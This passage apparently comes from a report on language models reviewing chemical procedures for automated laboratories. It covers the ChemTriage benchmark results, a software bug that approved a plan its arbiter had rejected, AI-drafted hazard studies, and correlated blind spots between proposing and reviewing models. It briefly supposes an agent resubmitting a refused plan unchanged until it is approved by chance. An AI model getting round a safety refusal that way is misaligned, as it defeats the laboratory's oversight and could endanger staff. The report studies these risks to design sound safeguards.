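Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this reading. They built 102 cases from 34 published chemical procedures. Each case described the goal, the criteria for success, the fixed constraints, what the published procedure required, and the laboratory's own records of its reagents, equipment and controls. Every procedure produced three cases with the same plan, in which only one local record differed. Chemists checked the cases and signed off the correct verdict for each:

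- approve, if the records supported every decisive requirement
- escalate, if a decisive fact was missing and nothing conflicted with the plan
- reject, if a record conflicted with the plan, whether or not other facts were missing

One plan called for 120.5 millilitres of the reagent dianisylmagnesium at 0.48 moles per litre, which supplies the right amount of reactive groups, 0.058 moles. A second version of the case gave no concentration, so a reviewer should have asked for it. A third version specified 0.20 moles per litre, so the same volume supplied only 42% of the target, and a reviewer should have rejected the plan.

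All three reviewers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which come in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, followed by Terra and Luna. The simplest reviewer used only Sol, which read the whole case once and gave a verdict with a short reason.

In ChemConsensus, one model drafted a plan and another chose specialists in areas such as chemistry, toxicology, fire safety and equipment. An arbiter weighed their reports, with up to three rounds of revision. An ordinary program then converted the findings into a verdict.

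ChemTriage used fewer models and kept a written list of requirements:

1. Terra listed the requirements and linked each one to the relevant local records. It marked each as established, unresolved or contradicted.
2. If an explicit criterion for success was unresolved or contradicted, the review ended there.
3. Otherwise, Sol reviewed the original case without seeing Terra's answers. Sol could also end the review by finding a failed criterion.
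4. For other requirements, the program kept the stricter of the two models' findings. If only Terra had raised a concern, Sol judged whether it was a reason to stop.
5. The program rejected the plan if it found a remaining contradiction, escalated it if it found a remaining gap, and otherwise approved it.

The table gives the results. The percentages cover only the cases for which a reviewer returned a verdict.

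| | Sol alone | ChemConsensus | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts returned, out of 102 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Supported plans approved | 16% | 52% | 38% |
| Plans with a missing fact escalated | 85% | 14% | 85% |
| Conflicting plans rejected | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Average of the three rates | 60% | 47% | 71% |
| Average time per case | 160 seconds | 20 minutes | 130 seconds |
| Average cost per case | 21 cents | $1.83 | 16 cents |

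A reviewer that picked verdicts at random would average 33%. Sol alone escalated 81% of the plans that had nothing missing, so its escalations gave the laboratory very little information, even though it looks good at noticing missing facts. ChemConsensus, by contrast, usually gave a definite answer when it should have asked a question.

ChemTriage was the most accurate overall. On the 96 cases completed by both ChemTriage and Sol running alone, ChemTriage averaged 11.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 20.4). It also cost less because Terra settled most cases without calling Sol.

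Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of requirements. On 30 cases that Zhang and colleagues used to develop the system, Sol's score rose from 25 to 29 when it had to make a list, and Terra alone also scored 29 with a list. On the main cases, the later stages changed nine of Terra's verdicts, correcting five and making four wrong. But among the cases Terra had screened, they cut the number of unsupported plans that ChemTriage approved from eight to five.

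#### What the error rates would mean in a laboratory

ChemTriage approved 13 of the 34 supported plans and held the other 21 unnecessarily. It also approved six of the 66 plans it should have stopped. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong approvals among such plans could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%.

Almost a third of its 19 approvals were therefore wrong, but only because two-thirds of the test plans were flawed. If 90% of a laboratory's plans were sound, the same error rates would produce about 34 correct approvals and one wrong one per 100 plans. The other 65 would need more work before they could go ahead.

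Of the 19 requests a day in the earlier example, ChemTriage would approve about seven and leave 12 for people, whose workload would fall from 14.4 hours a day to 9.3. ChemTriage would approve an unsupported plan about once every six days. Not all of these plans would be dangerous, since too little reagent often just gives a poor yield, but the laboratory could not assume they were harmless.

Some of the errors occurred because ChemTriage treated the presence of equipment or paperwork as proof of a specific fact. It approved the plan with the missing concentration, although the certificate gave only the reagent's name and the measurement method. It also approved a high-pressure carbon dioxide experiment because an autoclave was available, even though nobody had confirmed the temperature, pressure or proportions for the run. In a development case it made the opposite mistake, holding a synthesis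 because there were no X-ray data on a product that had not been made yet.

The models read individual numbers well. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one quantity at a time, Sol was right 94% of the time and Terra 98%, and both detected all 16 missing values. They did worse when they had to decide which facts mattered in a complete plan. Stating that a value was missing reduced wrong approvals slightly, from four to three out of 24 for a later version of ChemTriage and from five to two for Sol with a list of requirements. A request form should therefore mark a missing value as "not measured" instead of leaving out the line.

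The verdicts were not fully repeatable either. Zhang and colleagues ran the later version of ChemTriage three times on each of 64 variants of numerical cases, and its verdict changed between runs for seven of them. An agent that could resubmit a refused plan unchanged might get it approved by chance, so the software should keep the first refusal in force until the plan or the evidence changes.

#### A rejection that became an approval

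In one error unrelated to chemistry, ChemConsensus approved a plan even though the committee's arbiter had recommended rejection and given two reasons to stop. The published procedure, for a reaction involving selenium, required 48 hours at 110 °C. The local plan allowed only 24 hours at 90 °C and used less of all three reagents.

The mistake was in the program that produced the final verdict. It counted a specialist's concern only if it had a valid link to a published requirement or a local record. It discarded the rest, and if no concerns were left, it approved the plan whatever the arbiter had recommended. Zhang and colleagues reran the program on the same reports with each of the arbiter's three possible recommendations, and it approved the plan every time.

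They then changed a few lines of the program's code to preserve the arbiter's decisions to stop. In a small comparison, this made the whole committee much more cautious. Wrong approvals fell from three out of six to one out of six, while unnecessary holds rose from one out of four to three out of four.

A laboratory's software should put a plan on hold when a concern has no proper reference or when a model fails to answer. ChemConsensus returned no verdict in 16 of the 102 cases, mainly because of failures at the model provider. A laboratory that treated a missing answer as approval would have run all 16.

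#### What the test did not cover

Zhang and colleagues kept a published plan fixed and varied the local records, so they did not measure whether a reviewer can discover the hazards of a newly swapped reaction. A published procedure already lists the concentration, temperature and equipment the chemist needs, but when an agent swaps a reagent, there may be no written record of what the new mixture requires.

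In the swap from sodium borohydride to lithium aluminium hydride, for example, the local records could show that the new hydride was pure, the amount correct and the chiller working. A reviewer who only compared those records with the plan would approve the swap. A modern language model would probably identify the violent reaction between the new hydride and methanol, but it might miss the hazard in a less familiar combination.

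The test may also have been easier than real laboratory work. Language models helped to draft the local records, and the wording revealed some of the answers. A simple program that counted words in the one changed record identified the correct verdict in 92 of 102 cases. However, the program had the advantage of being given the record that mattered, and ChemTriage's accuracy changed little when Zhang and colleagues reworded a sample of the records. Notes written by busy technicians would still be a harder and more useful test.

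### Hazard studies written by language models

Studies of AI-generated HAZOP worksheets come closer to testing whether a model can discover hazards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same process diagram and instructions, and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

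The models' worksheets resembled an expert's work. Their F1 scores, which combine how much of the expert worksheet a model reproduced with how much of its own text matched, were all above 86%. But most of the accident scenarios in the worksheets did not make sense; only 19% to 37% were valid.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would have been valid, and an expert would have had to pick them out. The models also relied too much on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something. An automated laboratory may have nobody to carry out such safeguards.

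The four models were several generations old by late 2026, and one diagram is a narrow test, so the figures do not show what current models can do. But even for these models, speed and cost were not the obstacle, and Llama produced a worksheet for about one cent.

Liang and Sin (2026) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that their system drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A team that spent five minutes checking each row would need almost 17 hours, 50 times as long as the drafting. They present the system as a way to prepare drafts for experts. They relied on comparisons between models and on expert opinion because few industrial HAZOP studies are available to test against.

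An earlier study used a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how a control action could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) put 78 such questions to ChatGPT about three versions of a water heater. About 64% of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The proportion of incorrect words rose from about 11% to 36% as the heater became more complex. That version of ChatGPT is now outdated, but the effect of complexity is still worth testing because a chemical procedure has many more interactions than a water heater.

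Two years later, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models carried out assessments alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, from the same period, tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, and concluded that they were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

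A good test of hazard review for a chemistry agent would use real substitutions with known hazards and count how many of the dangerous ones the reviewer missed. A high score on a general test would not be enough. Dokas's 2026 review *From hallucinations to hazards* argues that standard benchmarks don't measure what safety-critical work needs, according to *AI in HAZOP*, an article by the consultancy Synergen OG.

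### How an AI draft can narrow a human review

Having an AI draft the analysis and a person check it seems a natural compromise. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this arrangement can produce worse results than leaving the person to work alone, for four reasons:

- The draft suggests which kinds of hazard to consider, and people find it harder to think of others.
- Checking the draft uses up time that people could have spent looking for what it omits.
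- People doubt a hazard that they have found themselves if the draft does not mention it.
- Managers see the draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the review.

Siddique turns the argument into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards, and an AI draft contains 65% of them. The four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find the rest to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of its normal level. Multiplied together, they leave about a tenth:

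0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer would then find only about 9% of the hazards missing from the draft, since 0.10 × 85% is about 9%. Together they would find 68%, compared with 85% for the engineer alone:

65% + (35% × 0.09) ≈ 68%

A draft would have to contain about 84% of the hazards for the engineer to do as well with it as without it, according to Siddique's formula. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which does not fit the formula.

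Siddique chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. The 30% is especially doubtful because it assumes that someone who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards finds 30% as many, and people may find the most obvious ones quickly. But even if they found 70% as many, the total would be only 72%, so the conclusion does not depend on that number.

Siddique cites an experiment outside safety engineering, with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The result makes a similar effect plausible in hazard reviews but does not show how large it would be.

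#### Letting people think first

A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by having people write their own analysis before they see the AI's. The AI then looks for hazards they missed. In Siddique's example, this raises the share of hazards found to 90%, because the engineer still finds the original 85% and the AI adds a few more.

People and the AI could also work separately and combine their results at the end. Siddique estimates 88% for this arrangement but assumes three people, so comparing that figure with one engineer's 85% makes the arrangement look better than it is. Alternatively, a laboratory could restrict the AI to clerical work such as formatting and checking references, which would save some time without affecting the analysis much.

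Working first without the AI improves the review but does not make it faster. For many changes, it might be enough for the reviewer to spend ten minutes listing the worst things the new mixture might do before opening the AI's draft. For 19 requests a day this would add about three hours of work, so a laboratory might reserve it for new reagents and reaction types.

The laboratory could also measure the effect by occasionally removing a known hazard from an AI draft and checking whether reviewers add it back. Someone would have to restore any hazard the reviewers missed before the robot ran anything. If reviewers caught the missing hazard less often with the draft than without it, the laboratory would know that the draft was making their reviews worse.

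### When the proposing and reviewing models are alike

A second model helps only if it catches hazards the first one missed. Suppose the model proposing experiments fails to recognise 10 out of 100 dangerous substitutions, and the reviewing model also misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one substitution will get past both models, but if they have the same gaps in their knowledge, all ten will.

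In Siddique's calculation for people and an AI working separately, the three people and the AI together miss 12% of the hazards, nearly all because of blind spots that Siddique assumes they share. Adding a fourth person with the same blind spots would hardly change the result.

The ChemTriage test offers some evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. ChemTriage and Sol alone were both wrong on 19 cases, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 18 of them. Both systems used Sol, so some overlap is to be expected. But both also held most of the supported plans, 20 out of 32 for ChemTriage and 27 out of 32 for Sol alone. If each had picked those plans independently, they would still have held about 17 of the same ones:

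20 × 27 / 32 ≈ 17

Most of the shared mistakes were therefore probably unnecessary holds, which delay work but do not let a dangerous experiment through. Shared mistaken approvals would be more worrying. Of the six unsupported plans that ChemTriage approved, Sol working alone had escalated at least two, including the one with the missing concentration. In that case Terra had failed to produce a valid list, so Sol made the decision in both systems. Sol detected the problem when given the case directly but not when working through a list of requirements.

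Asking the same model again in a different way can thus catch some errors. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so a laboratory still needs outside evidence such as calorimeter tests. The laboratory should also test the proposing and reviewing models on the same set of known dangerous substitutions and count how many both miss. Buying the models from different companies may reduce this number, but the laboratory would need to do the count to know by how much.

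### Which reviews can run at machine speed

Range checks can keep pace with an automated laboratory. The Toronto software compared each request with the approved limits without delaying the campaign, and the same approach can also check simple chemical rules. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that stores container volumes, maximum stirring speeds and tables of compatible chemicals as rules. Software checks each plan against these rules in a simulation before the robot starts, and rejects combinations of reagents that could react dangerously.

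Such a check is fast because people have already done the slow work of building the table. If an agent proposes a reagent that is not in the table, the software should hold the plan. Software can also estimate the heat of many intended reactions from molecular structures, but even a good estimate leaves out unexpected side reactions.

The Toronto researchers suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent described in a June 2026 preprint by a group that included some of them. It would assess the hazards before a person approved the campaign's limits. Speed would matter little at that stage, because the assessment would delay only the start of the campaign. The researchers did not use the agent in their own campaign, so that campaign provides no evidence of how well the combination would work.

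Software can do only part of a checklist review on its own. The case for letting it act alone is strongest for rejecting plans. ChemTriage wrongly rejected none of the 67 supported or incomplete plans for which it returned a verdict. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 4%, but a wrong rejection does little harm if the agent can correct its plan or ask a person to look at it. Software can also escalate a plan and name the missing fact. If that fact is a concentration, a technician may be able to read it off the bottle in a minute, without involving the reviewer.

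Approval is different, because a wrong approval can injure someone. A laboratory might let software approve a familiar change if the products and waste are harmless and the amounts are so small that the heat and gas would be harmless even on a pessimistic estimate. A person should decide on other changes, using the facts the software has collected. If this cut each review from 45 minutes to 15, the 19 requests a day would take less than five hours. That saving is a guess, and the laboratory would need to check that reviewers were not just agreeing with the software faster.

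Present evidence suggests that a full study cannot keep pace with an automated laboratory. For a new oxidant, an AI could search the literature and draft a worksheet within half an hour. A calorimeter scan would take another 74 minutes plus preparation, and three people might then need an hour or two to discuss the results. If everyone were available and the scan led to no new questions, an agent that requested a review in the morning could have an answer by late afternoon.

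The laboratory can do some of this testing before the agent requests an oxidant. Scanning twenty likely oxidants, each mixed with the intended solvent, would take about 25 hours on one instrument, not counting preparation and cooling. If people first checked that the mixtures were safe to prepare, the scans could run over a weekend before the campaign. The team would still have to study any oxidant the agent chose, but it would not have to wait for the scan.
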